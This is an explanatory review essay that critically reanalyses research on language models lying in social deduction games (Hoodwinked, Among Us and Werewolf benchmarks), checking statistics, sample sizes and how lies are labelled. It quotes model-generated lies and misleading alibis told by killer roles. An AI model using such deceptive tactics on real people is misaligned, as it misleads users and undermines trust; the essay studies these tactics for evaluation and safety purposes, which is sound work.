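# Can language models keep up a lie in a deception game, and are larger models more persuasive?

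## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In a social deduction game, a few players hold a secret hostile role and the rest try to identify them by talking and voting. Dmitry Davidoff devised the best-known one, Mafia, in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with a different theme, and the video game *Among Us* (2018) adds a map where players move around and do chores. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play these games against one another. The rules give some players a reason to lie, and the game software logs what happened, so researchers can check what a player says against what the player did.

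In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) claimed that language models can keep up a coherent lie through a simple game and that larger models are more persuasive. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) still cite a version of this claim among earlier findings in *Lies We Can See*. The two parts need separate evidence, because a model could keep its story consistent for twenty turns and convince nobody, or sway a vote with one well-chosen sentence without having a story to keep up.

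### How a language model plays

A language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during pre-training to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, and can change its behaviour without changing its size.

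Researchers get a model to play by writing a program, called a harness, that runs the game and turns each moment into a prompt. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with a text version of *Among Us*. Each player's prompt contains the rules, the player's secret role, who and what is in the same room, and a list of allowed actions. The model replies with a condensed memory of recent events, a passage of reasoning, and its chosen action. In a meeting, the only allowed action is to speak. The harness then copies what the player said into the other players' prompts, and the next player takes its turn.

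A model's parameters do not change during play, so it can keep track of its own alibi only if the alibi is in the prompt, either because the harness put it there or because the model wrote it into its summary. Keeping up a lie therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Ahn and colleagues, whose models see a three-dimensional *Among Us* through images, built a harness that let them vary five parts separately: the player's view of the map, memory, planning, reflection after meetings, and the style of the prompt. A study that keeps all five fixed cannot show how much of the lying is due to the model itself.

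The game alternates between two phases. In the private phase (night in Mafia, the task phase in *Among Us*), the hostile players may kill others. In the public phase, the survivors talk and then vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. In both *Among Us* studies, a tie removes nobody. The majority wins by voting out every hostile player or, in *Among Us*, by finishing its tasks. The hostile side wins once it has as many players as the majority, which can then no longer outvote it. Ahn and colleagues use eight players, two of them hostile, allow each up to three speaking turns per meeting, and give the hostile side the win if a match runs past 200 steps. A hostile player can therefore win without telling a lie that anyone believes, either by reaching the step limit or by killing quickly and unseen.

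A deceiver is the hostile player in any of these games, whether the role is called killer, impostor, werewolf or mafioso. A listener is any player or person whom the deceiver or persuader tries to influence. In the experiments named so far, the listeners are also language models.

### Lies, deception and bluffs

Philosophers do not agree on a single definition of lying. The most common one, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), requires that the speaker make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions is disputed, but a more modest definition is enough for a game: a lie is a statement the speaker has grounds to treat as false, made so that a listener will believe it. The prompt provides those grounds. If it records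 that the player has just killed someone in Electrical, then "I was in Medbay the whole time", an example from Milkowski and Weninger, is a lie. An innocent player who says something false because they mixed up two rooms is not lying.

Invented testimony is harder to classify. Suppose the deceiver says "Blue was in Storage" with no idea where Blue was, and the prompt neither supports nor contradicts the statement. This isn't a lie under the traditional definition, but the philosopher Thomas Carson holds that it is enough for the speaker not to believe the statement. The number of lies counted in a game therefore depends on which definition the researchers use. A model judge, which is a language model that labels or scores other models' statements, often does the counting, as in both *Among Us* studies.

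A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception requires causing a false belief, whether by lying, by making true but misleading statements, or by staying silent. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by an AI system as regularly leading others to believe false things in order to achieve some end other than telling the truth. This definition is worded so that it doesn't depend on whether the system has beliefs or goals. Regularity matters because one wrong guess by one listener is weak evidence of deception.

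Milkowski and Weninger give the example of a player who says "I finished my tasks quickly" without mentioning a killing nearby. The remark may be true, but it deceives the others if they conclude that the player has nothing to report. Whether silence can deceive is more contentious, since some philosophers distinguish keeping people ignorant from deceiving them. But a killer who stays silent while the others blame an innocent player does more than keep them ignorant, because the killer lets them go on holding a specific false belief.

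Equivocation is vague or hedged speech that misleads without stating anything false. Milkowski and Weninger give the example "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." This is equivocation if the speaker is a bystander who would rather not get involved, but the second half is false if the speaker did the killing in Storage. A judge who sees only the meeting transcript cannot tell whether the sentence is equivocation or a lie.

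To bluff is to feign strength or knowledge in a setting where everyone expects players to do so. In poker, a bluff is a large bet on a weak hand, which is not a statement and so cannot be a lie. In social deduction games, bluffs are usually verbal, and innocent players can make them too. For example, a player who saw nothing might say, "I know who did it, and I'll name you unless you own up." By the working definition above, that is a lie, but Carson would hesitate to call it one. In his view, two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits to each other do not lie, because neither is vouching for the truth of what he says and both know it. One could say the same of every player in a game of Mafia, including the killer. The comparison is imperfect, because a killer who denies the killing hopes the others will believe the denial and vote accordingly.

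The claim also requires the lie to be coherent, meaning that it agrees with the speaker's other statements, the speaker's actions and what listeners already know. The Medbay alibi fails if the same player later mentions passing through Storage, or if another player was in Medbay and found it empty. Actions can also expose a lie, and Ahn and colleagues have a label for players whose votes contradict what they said in the chat. A lie can pass all these checks and still be completely false, so coherence does not measure honesty. A short game is a weak test of coherence because a player who speaks once and then faces a vote has had little chance to contradict itself.

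### Persuasion is something else

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments on people, defines persuasion as a deliberate effort to move what people think or do towards a position chosen beforehand, measured by how people respond. The definition applies whether or not the persuader is truthful. A witness who truthfully says "I saw Red do it" and wins the vote has persuaded the other players without deceiving anyone. A killer whose denial nobody believes has lied, but has neither persuaded nor deceived. A killer who pretends to do a chore in front of the others may deceive them without making an argument.

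Experiments on people usually report a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people a model tried to persuade and a control group.

Persuasive effect = average opinion of the people the model tried to persuade − average opinion of the control group

If the first group ends at 54 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100 and the control group ends at 50, the effect is 4 points. The control group accounts for changes in answers that have nothing to do with the model. Games use votes instead of such a scale, and when all the players are models, models cast the votes. Strictly, the definition used by Noels and colleagues excludes votes cast by models, so "more persuasive" in the claim may refer to persuading other models, people or both. Evidence about one group of listeners does not necessarily apply to the other.

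### Four meanings of "larger"

O'Gara's abstract contrasts "more advanced" models with "smaller" ones, although the paper ranks its models by academic benchmark scores. Ahn and colleagues use the word "stronger". Noels and colleagues treat a model's scale and capabilities as one factor. These terms cover at least four differences between models, and benchmark scores reflect all of them.

| Meaning of "larger" | What differs | A comparison that comes close to isolating it |
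|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Model size | Several sizes from one family, with the same training text and the same post-training |
| More training computation | Parameters, the amount of text, or both | Saved copies of one model from different points in its pre-training |
| A newer release | Whatever the developer changed | None, because a release usually changes several things at once |
| Different post-training | Behaviour, at a fixed size | One pre-trained model with two kinds of post-training |

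Model size, strictly, is the number of parameters. "Scale" is looser and also covers the computation used in pre-training, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb links the two:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations on one trillion tokens and fifteen times as many on fifteen trillion, but the model's size stays the same. The largest training runs of 2025 likely used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The formula also shows a weakness in the table's first comparison. If every model in a family is trained on the same text, the models with more parameters also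 take more computation, so the comparison can't separate the two meanings of "larger" unless the developer trains the bigger models on less text.

Release date is the least informative of the four. A newer model may have fewer parameters than its predecessor, and developers of commercial models often don't disclose the number. Post-training is the most likely to mislead, because it can make a model more or less willing to lie without changing its parameter count. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the same international assessment, improvements in capability also come increasingly from post-training. When two models from different years or companies play the same game and one deceives better, any of the four could be the reason.

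### Skill and propensity

Deception skill is how well a model deceives when its task calls for deception. Propensity to deceive is how often a model deceives when it could do otherwise. An actor who plays a convincing swindler has the skill, but his performance isn't evidence that he cheats his friends.

Social deduction games mostly measure skill at deception, because the prompt gives the model a role that loses if the other players discover it. Ahn and colleagues compare a prompt that lists deception tactics with worked examples and one that gives only the game rules and the role. The second prompt leaves more of the lying to the model, but even then, confessing would nearly forfeit the game. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly distinguishes the ability to deceive, which can be expected to grow with newer and larger models, from the objective, which comes from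 the prompt.

Measuring propensity requires a setting in which the model can choose to be honest. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks such as coding, reports how often models deceive under neutral conditions and under conditions that induce deception. The neutral rate is closer to a measure of propensity. The gap between the two rates shows how easily a model gives in to pressure, but it doesn't measure skill, because a model can deceive at every opportunity and do it badly.

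### The questions a study has to answer

The order matters, because a mistake in an early answer spoils the later ones.

1. What did the experiment behind the claim measure, and which models did it compare?
2. Which of the deceiver's statements were lies, and who decided: the game log, a person or a model judge?
3. Did the lies agree with one another, with the deceiver's actions and with what the listeners knew, and over how many turns?
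4. Did the listeners believe them, or did the deceiver win for some other reason?
5. Do larger models do better in the same game, against the same opponents and with the same harness, and in which of the four senses are they larger?
6. How far do models move the opinions of people, and how much of that does size add?
7. Do false claims persuade as well as true ones, and how do models compare with people who persuade for a living?
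8. What does a lie told in a game show about intent? *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) lists it as an open problem whether playing a deceptive character is strategic deception at all.
9. How much danger outside the game follows from any of this?

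## The Hoodwinked experiment of 2023 and what its table shows

O'Gara posted *Hoodwinked* on 5 July 2023 and revised it on 4 August, less than five months after GPT-4's release. Other researchers had already studied AI agents in *Among Us*, but those agents could not talk, so the killers could not lie in words. O'Gara let the killer speak and counted how often the other players then voted the killer out.

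### The house, the key and the killer

The example games in the paper have four players, one of whom is the killer. The house has a hallway, a bedroom, a bathroom and a kitchen, and every room except the hallway has two places to search for the key. On each turn, the program gives a player a numbered list of actions, such as going to the kitchen or searching the closet, and the model picks one. The killer's list also includes killing anyone in the same room. Innocent players win by finding the key and unlocking the door, or by banishing the killer. The killer wins by killing the others before either happens.

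Each murder leads to a meeting. The program identifies the killer to any player who was in the room, and each survivor then makes one statement of at most 50 tokens, or about two sentences. They speak in turn, so a player who has already spoken can't answer a later accusation. Then they all vote at once. As in the two *Among Us* studies, a tie removes nobody. The program adds the discussion and the votes to every player's prompt.

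The killer's prompt warns that witnesses will talk, and ends with "Tonight, deception is your friend." The game therefore measures deception skill.

In the paper's main example, Lena kills Bryce in the hallway and Sally sees it. Sally names Lena and asks the others to vote her out. Lena answers that she was "in the bathroom the whole time" and that Sally must be trying to frame her. This is a lie by the working definition, since Lena's own prompt records the killing. It is a fairly good lie, because it explains both where she was and why Sally would accuse her, but Tim, who saw nothing, still finds Sally's accusation "pretty convincing".

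Two longer examples in the appendix show that one bystander can decide the game. In one, Bob kills Tim in the kitchen and Sally accuses him. Bob replies that he was in the hallway the whole time, although he had walked from the bedroom through the hallway to the kitchen. Lena, who saw nothing, decides that the killer is either Bob or Sally and votes against Sally, who has to leave. Bob then kills Lena and wins. In the other game, Tim kills Regan in the kitchen and makes nearly the same denial, but the bystander sides with the witness and Tim has to leave.

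The innocent players' statements in these games are odd too. Bob's prompt lists only Tim in the kitchen with him, so Sally either walked in during that turn or invented her testimony and happened to be right. In the game that Tim loses, the bystander who "didn't see anything" was in the kitchen at the start of the turn. She may have left before the murder. If she didn't, she failed to notice a murder in front of her, and a killer can escape the vote of such a player without deceiving anyone.

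### What talking changed

To measure the effect of discussion, O'Gara had GPT-3.5 play 100 games in which the players voted without talking and 100 in which they talked first. The players banished the killer in 32% of the silent games and 43% of the games with discussion. With GPT-3 Curie, an older model, the rate rose from 33% to 55%. Talking hurt the killers on balance, because innocent players could share what they had seen. With 100 games of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points. Curie's rise of 22 points is well above that, but GPT-3.5's rise of 11 could be chance.

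The killers' lies may still have had an effect that the average doesn't show. O'Gara therefore separated innocent voters who had seen the murder from those who hadn't. Those who hadn't seen it can only learn who did it from the discussion. Eyewitnesses already know, but the discussion gives the killer a chance to confuse them. If eyewitnesses vote less accurately after a discussion, that suggests the killer's story had some effect.

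Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time with one. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses voted for the killer every time in both conditions. The 12-point drop comes from Curie alone, although O'Gara presents it in the introduction as a finding about eyewitnesses in general.

The 12-point drop is also weak evidence because it comes from few votes. Across all the pairings, games averaged about 1.4 murders, and about one murder in five had an eyewitness. If Curie's games were typical, 100 of them had roughly 28 murders with an eyewitness. With about 30 votes on each side, the margin of error on the difference is more than 20 points.

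Even if the drop is real, lies may not have caused it. Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the wrong player 18% of the time when nobody had said anything to them. A weak model that makes such mistakes might make more when its prompt is longer and contains more names, whatever the killer says. Games in which the innocent players talked and the killer kept silent would have helped separate the two explanations, but O'Gara reports none.

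### Reworking the "18 of 24"

In the main experiment, O'Gara had one model play the killer and one model play all the innocents. The models, in order of their scores on academic benchmarks, were OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 Chat and GPT-4. Each of the 16 pairings played 50 or 100 games. The table gives the percentage of games in which the players banished the killer, so a lower figure means the killer did better. The averages are calculated from the published figures and don't appear in the paper.

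| Killer | Ada innocents | Curie innocents | GPT-3.5 innocents | GPT-4 innocents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 40% | 72% | 66% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 48% | 56% | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 12% | 43% | 46% | 28.75% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 28% | 43% | 26% | 30.5% |
| Average | 29.75% | 34% | 56.5% | 52.5% | |

The figure for Curie against Curie is 56% in the published table and 55% in the text.

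The headline result compares two killers at a time against the same innocent model. Four killers make six pairs, and with four innocent models that gives 24 comparisons. The more advanced killer had the lower banishment rate in 18 of them. O'Gara also averages over the comparisons and finds that players banished the less advanced killer in 51% of games and the more advanced one in 36%. (The table yields 51.4% and 35.0%.)

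The result looks different once the comparisons are sorted by the killers involved, which again is arithmetic on the published table.

| Killers compared | Comparisons | More advanced killer did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ada or Curie against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 16 | 16 |
| Ada against Curie | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 | 4 | 1 (and one tie) |

The table shows killers improving only once, between the GPT-3 models and their successors, although the claim that "more advanced models are more effective killers" suggests steady improvement. Players banished GPT-3 killers in 57% of games on average and the newer killers in 30%. Within each generation, a higher benchmark score didn't help. Curie did worse than Ada against three of the four innocent models. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 against two, tied against one, and did better only when the innocents were also GPT-4. O'Gara acknowledges that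 the correlation is imperfect and that GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on most measures.

Ada and Curie are the only pair in the study that comes close to a comparison of sizes, because they belong to the same family and Curie is much larger. Players banished Curie in 61% of games and Ada in 52.5%, so the pair doesn't support the claim that larger models are more persuasive. The difference is within the margin of error, so it isn't good evidence that larger models are worse at playing the killer either.

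The innocents also improved in a single step, between GPT-3 and the later models. GPT-3 innocents caught the killer in 32% of games, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 innocents did so in 54.5% on average. Models improved almost as much at catching the killer as at avoiding detection when they played the killer.

Some later accounts overlook these distinctions. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), larger models deceived smaller ones in the game, and GPT-4 killers got away with murder more often than killers run by smaller models. That is correct if the smaller models are Ada and Curie, but it doesn't hold for GPT-3.5. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Chat or GPT-4, so outsiders can't say which is larger. Park and colleagues, including O'Gara, wrote that GPT-4 managed to kill players "while convincing the survivors that it was innocent". It may have done so in some games,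 but the banishment rate doesn't show how many, because a killer also avoids banishment if the other players fail to agree on a suspect.

### How much could be chance

A rate near 50%, measured over 50 games, has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points in either direction:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

With 100 games, the margin of error on a rate is about 10 percentage points. When two rates come from 50 games each, the margin of error on their difference can reach 20 points.

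The paper doesn't list which pairings played 50 games and which played 100, but most probably played 50. Fifty games can only produce even percentages, so the three of the 16 pairings with odd percentages (25%, 43% and 43%) must have played 100. The other 13 percentages are all even, which would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 times if those pairings had all played 100 games too. By comparison, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), a study of a simplified form of Mafia, has 100 games for each of 140 configurations.

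If each even-numbered percentage comes from 50 games, 14 of the 16 gaps between GPT-3 killers and newer killers exceed their margins of error, which is hard to explain by chance. Only two of the eight gaps between killers of the same generation exceed their margins, both narrowly. In those two, GPT-4 killers did better than GPT-3.5 killers against GPT-4 innocents but worse against Curie innocents.

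Another problem with the count of 18 is that the 24 comparisons are not independent. They reuse 16 figures, each of which enters three comparisons. If the GPT-3.5 killer had a lucky run against the Ada innocents, that would skew its comparisons with Ada, Curie and GPT-4. Some results also follow from others. Against Ada innocents, GPT-3.5 did better than Ada and Ada did better than Curie, so GPT-3.5 had to do better than Curie.

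If the 24 comparisons were separate coin tosses, 18 or more would favour the more advanced killer about 1.1% of the time. If each innocent model instead ranked the four killers at random, that would happen about 3% of the time. Both calculations treat each innocent model as a fresh test, although the same four killers appear every time. A claim about advanced models in general rests on four data points. If benchmark scores had nothing to do with deception, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would still take the top two places one time in six.

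### What else changed between the generations

The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 is real in this game, but several things changed along with size, most obviously post-training. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Chat and GPT-4 to hold conversations, using people's ratings of their answers. It is less clear how Ada and Curie had been trained, because OpenAI offered each both as a plain text predictor and in a version trained to follow instructions. ParlAI's *GPT3*, a documentation page for software that connects chatbot researchers to OpenAI's models, lists the instruction-following versions, text-ada-001 and text-curie-001. The *Hoodwinked* paper gives only the names "GPT-3 Ada" and "GPT-3 Curie", which could mean either version.

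If O'Gara used the plain predictors, only some of the models in the game had learned to answer requests. A plain predictor asked to defend itself might continue the story or write another player's line instead. If the study used the instruction-following versions, the gap in post-training was smaller, but their post-training was still of an earlier, simpler kind.

Later research hasn't settled how much each factor contributes. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that GPT-4 can carry out deception strategies that an older GPT-3 model could not, but leaves open whether the cause is size, memorisation from larger datasets, or newer training methods such as learning from human feedback. *Among Us*, a 2025 test environment based on the video game of the same name, provides some evidence about training. Across 18 models, those trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a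 model for successful outputs, were comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it. That fits the idea that post-training helps a model playing the killer, but it doesn't explain why the newer models in *Hoodwinked* were also so much better at catching killers.

The harness also put the GPT-3 models at a disadvantage. They could read less text at once than the newer models, and when a game's history grew too long, the program replaced the earliest turns with an ellipsis. A GPT-3 killer could lose the record of where it had been, making it harder to invent a consistent alibi. According to O'Gara, this happened only occasionally.

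O'Gara also checked whether the more advanced killers won by playing more carefully rather than by lying better. They waited longer before their first murder in 75% of comparisons, but they killed in front of witnesses almost as often as the less advanced killers (20% of their murders against 21%) and committed about as many murders per game (1.40 against 1.38). From this and the voting patterns, O'Gara concludes that their advantage probably arose in the discussions.

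Frequent escapes deserve more attention than they get in the paper, because they could lower the banishment rate without any deception. In 79% of comparisons, more innocent players escaped from the more advanced killer. If one innocent escapes and the killer then murders another, only the killer and one innocent remain to vote. If they vote for each other, the vote is tied and the killer stays.

### A player's objections

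O'Gara set up a website where readers could play against GPT-3.5, to gather data on whether models can deceive people. One reader reported in an online discussion that the site was counting votes for the wrong player, sometimes for one who had already left the game. The reader pointed out that this would invalidate the results if it had also happened in the experiments.

The author replied that the website had several bugs, but that all the data in the paper came from a separate command-line version of the game that had none of them. The author later traced the fault to code on the web page that collected every list of voting options in the prompt instead of only the most recent one, and published the fix. This answers the objection, since the models' games never went through the web page.

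The same reader had noticed that AI players sometimes vote to banish themselves. The author had deliberately allowed this as a basic test of whether a model understands the game, and added that smaller models generally do it more often. This is a bigger problem for the result than the faulty website. When three players are left, a killer who votes for itself needs only one more vote to be banished. Such self-votes may partly explain the high banishment rates for Ada and Curie. An innocent player who votes for itself protects the killer instead. The game data are public, so anyone could recount the votes without the self-votes.

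The votes of individual innocents are the best evidence that the discussions mattered. In 19 of the 24 comparisons, players who hadn't seen the murder were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer. Neither self-votes by killers nor a shortage of voters can easily explain that. Among eyewitnesses, the more advanced killers came out ahead in only 55% of comparisons, which is close to an even split. The newer models therefore had their advantage mainly with listeners who had nothing but talk to go on, which is where a better lie should help most. (The 19 comparisons overlap in the same way as the 18, so the count again looks stronger than it is.)

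But a bad defence by the older models would produce the same pattern. If Ada answers an accusation with an irrelevant remark, the bystanders have a reason to suspect it, and GPT-4 can do better just by writing a relevant denial. O'Gara reports that killers often lied and blamed others, and quotes examples, but doesn't count the lies or score their consistency. We can't tell from the votes alone how much of the difference comes from skilled lying and how much from the ability to answer a question.

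### How long a lie had to last

The game is a much weaker test of whether models can keep up a lie. Games averaged about 1.4 murders, so they averaged at most about 1.4 discussions, and the killer made one statement in each. Some murders led to no discussion. When Bob killed Lena, the game ended because nobody else was left. In a four-player game, a killer who gets an innocent player banished at the first meeting has only one person left to kill, so there is no second discussion.

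A killer who speaks once has no earlier statement to contradict, and if there is a second meeting, it can normally read its first statement in the prompt. The other players also can't test the story by asking questions. Sally can't ask Lena which rooms she passed through on her way to the bathroom, so after giving her alibi, Lena never has to add a detail that might be wrong.

*Hoodwinked* limited each statement to 50 tokens, which gave the average killer room for about 70 tokens of defence in an entire game, or roughly 50 words. Later researchers have built longer games, such as the hidden-role game in *LieCraft*, which Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues designed to address limitations of earlier game-based tests.

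## Deciding which statements in a game are lies

Researchers need a rule for labelling each statement before they can count the lies in a game. They can check the statement against the game log, ask the speaker about it in private, or use a model as a judge, and these methods can give different labels to the same statement. O'Gara did not count lies in *Hoodwinked*.

Suppose that Red, a deceiver in *Among Us*, kills Green in Electrical and escapes to Medbay through a vent, a passage that only deceivers can use. Blue walks into Medbay a moment later and sees Red. At the meeting, Red gives a false alibi, "I was in Medbay the whole time", which is Milkowski and Weninger's example of a lie. A more careful Red would say "Blue saw me in Medbay", which is true but just as misleading.

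### Checking the game log

The log shows Red in Electrical at the time of the killing, so the first alibi is false. A program can check any claim about a player's location or actions this way and will get the same result every time. But the second alibi passes this check, because Blue did see Red in Medbay.

The complete log is also the wrong standard, because it contains things the speaker never knew. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, dealt with this problem when they labelled 2,360 statements by people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf. In that version of the game, the Robber can swap cards with another player during the night. A player who says "I'm the Seer" after losing the Seer card is wrong, but isn't lying. The labelling rule therefore compares a claim φ with K, the speaker's private knowledge at that moment:

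- TRUE if K implies φ
- FALSE if K implies that φ is false
- NEUTRAL in every other case

For a language model, K is whatever the prompt contains. If the harness has cut the killing from Red's prompt to save space, Red's alibi is still false, but Red has no grounds to think so. Even with the right K, the rule can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. If a crewmate forgets a trip through Storage that its prompt records, and contradicts it, the rule labels that statement FALSE, just as it does Red's alibi.

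Most statements are labeled NEUTRAL, including questions, guesses, suggestions and invented testimony. The percentages published by Kang and colleagues imply that only about 127 of the 819 statements by novice players could be checked, so the rate of lying depends heavily on which statements are counted. Among experienced players, 52% of statements about their own role were false, compared with 19% among novices, but such statements are a small part of what players say.

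Promises need a different check, since they are neither true nor false when the player makes them. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 model players share resources and can attack one another. It treats deception as a gap between what players announce and what they later do in private. This catches broken promises, but some of those will be from players who changed their minds and did not lie.

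### Asking the speaker

If Red answers candidly, asking it privately allows the researcher to identify both alibis as deceptive, including the true one that the log check misses. This method fails if Red also lies to the researcher, or if Red and the researcher mean different things by "deceptive".

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues used this method in *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on Werewolf. Each game has four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer, who can learn another player's role at night, and a Doctor, who can protect someone from being killed. After each statement, the speaker privately rates its honesty and, if it was deceptive, labels it as omission, distortion, fabrication or misdirection. The other players separately judge whether the statement was deceptive.

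Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive (71%), and Werewolves labelled 56 of 74 (76%). The difference is about 4 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the labels barely distinguish Werewolves from Villagers, who have no murderous role to hide. The Villagers' rate may be high because omission was the most common type of deception, and a Villager may count keeping a suspicion to itself as an omission, though few people would call that a lie. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that asking players to evaluate their own honesty may change how they play.

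The paper's totals also conflict with one another. According to the abstract, the games produced 7,320 statements and Werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns. The results section gives a total of 324 statements, 69.4% of them deceptive, and a later breakdown by type gives 710, 40% of them deceptive. The 324 can't be every statement from 100 games, because eight players would then have made only about three statements per game between them. The abstract on the NeurIPS workshop's page repeats the 31% but gives 7,230 statements, apparently with two digits swapped. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often Werewolves lie until someone recounts the logs, which Agarwal and colleagues have released.

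The problem carries over to the judgements of the other players, because the paper scores them against the speakers' own labels. Its headline is that listeners were right in 71–73% of the cases where they called a statement deceptive. But the published counts show that 1,228 of the 1,711 judgements, or 72%, concerned statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive. A listener who made accusations at random would have been right 72% of the time. (The counts themselves give a slightly higher precision than the headline, 77%.)

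Listeners flagged omissions more often than fabrications in Agarwal and colleagues' table, although the paper also concludes that omissions tend to go unnoticed while fabrications get caught. On average, 57.5% of listeners flagged an omission, 40.1% flagged a fabrication, and 51.4% flagged a statement that the speaker considered honest. There were only 28 fabrications, so the order could easily change in a larger sample.

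The suspicion scores are more informative because they can be compared with the players' roles, which the game fixes. The program blends each new judgement of a player into a running score. Average suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, or 1.6 points per round, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed around 45%. The gap became clear only from the third round on. Listeners may have noticed lies, but a Seer who announces what it learned at night would also raise the Werewolves' scores. Later rounds also come only from longer games, so the players in them may differ from those in early rounds.

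Asking a player about facts is safer than asking whether it is being honest. If Red tells the researcher "I was in Electrical" and tells the meeting "I was in Medbay", Red isn't simply confused. If Red tells both "I was in Medbay", it could be either mistaken or lying to both. Mirakhor (2026) similarly asks players what they believe at fixed points in each meeting in AmongUs-X, a benchmark covering 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. Some researchers instead look for signs of what the model internally represents as true.

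### Asking a model judge

A model judge can read thousands of statements and, unlike a check against the game log, can recognise vagueness or a suspicious omission. Its accuracy depends on the information it is given.

Kang and colleagues labeled the statements with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it a rulebook and a record of everything that happened at night. Its labels matched people's on 96.6% of a sample of the novice players' statements. They then had 12 models label the same kind of statements from the conversation, without the record. In that test, Gemini was right about only 26% of the novice statements that were true or false. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 72% on all statements but 5% on the true or false ones, because it labeled nearly everything NEUTRAL. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the transcript alone still won't show where a player was.

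The judge in the *Among Us* test environment also sees the player's role, memory and private reasoning. It scores lying and deception separately, each from 1 to 10. The prompt defines lying as "purely about factual correctness", so an innocent player's mistake counts as a lie. Red's second alibi should get a low score for lying and a high one for deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who built the environment, checked the scores by reading examples and found that the judge rarely used the range from 3 to 7 but got the yes-or-no labels right. They don't report how often the judge agreed with a person.

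A judge that is told who the deceivers are may find deception in whatever they say. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that their deception label correlates strongly with the impostor role. If the label mostly repeats the role, it adds little, since the log already contains the role. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf games played by models in Chinese, warns that a speaker's assigned role doesn't establish whether any particular statement is true. For example, a werewolf who says "Player 3 hasn't spoken yet" is usually telling the truth.

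### Where the 91% comes from

Milkowski and Weninger made the most extensive use of a model judge among these studies. They ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew and impostors, with four to eight players, all copies of Meta's Llama 3.2. The players made 34,882 usable statements in meetings, and Gemini sorted them by type of deception. Equivocation made up 91.2% of what the paper calls deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The other 6% were missing or uninterpretable.

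Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the models prefer ambiguity to outright lies. They suggest that safety training penalizes false statements but tolerates, or even rewards, hedging. That could be true, but a simpler explanation is that the result comes from the labels. The published list has the three kinds of deception and a category for broken output, but no category for truthful statements. If Gemini had to choose from that list, "equivocation" was the closest fit for one. That would explain why equivocation also dominates among crewmates, who have no killing to hide.

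A second set of labels in the same paper also suggests that falsification was probably rare. Gemini sorted the statements by what the speaker was doing with them and labeled 98% as directives, which are attempts to get others to act, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." A directive makes no claim, so it can't be a lie. But the 98% figure is also doubtful. Gemini sorted the statements three times and gave the same answer all three times for only 40.9% of them. If each run had labeled 98% as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%.

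The game probably lowers the share of lies as well, because every survivor speaks three times per meeting and most have nothing to report. But the game can't be the whole explanation. The *Among Us* test environment has nearly the same rules, including three rounds of discussion, and its judge found that crewmates almost never lied, while impostors were truthful "in some cases". That study used different models and also let its judge label statements as true, so we can't tell whether the models or the label made the difference. A weak model that fills its turns with generic advice could also produce the pattern without preferring ambiguity. Milkowski and Weninger have published their data, so someone could settle much of this by adding a "truthful" label and checking claims about locations against the log.

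The paper's check of Gemini's labels doesn't establish that they are accurate. Two people, Gemini and ChatGPT each labelled 50 statements. The two people agreed on 73%, Gemini agreed with people on 86%, and the two models agreed on 64%. At a falsification rate of 2.2%, a random sample of 50 would contain about one falsification, which is far too few to show whether Gemini recognises lies. Two coders who assigned labels at random in the paper's overall proportions would agree 84% of the time. The paper also reports a kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, of 0.83, but this compares Gemini's runs with one another, and they could be consistently wrong.

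No type of deception predicted who won, but this doesn't rule out a sizeable effect, at least for outright lies. Judging by the published coefficient and p-value, each additional falsification could have changed the impostors' odds of winning by anywhere from a cut of almost half to an increase of about a fifth. Equivocation rose with the number of players voted out (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger read as a response to social pressure. But players can only vote someone out after a meeting, and more meetings mean more statements of every kind, so equivocation could have risen without any added pressure.

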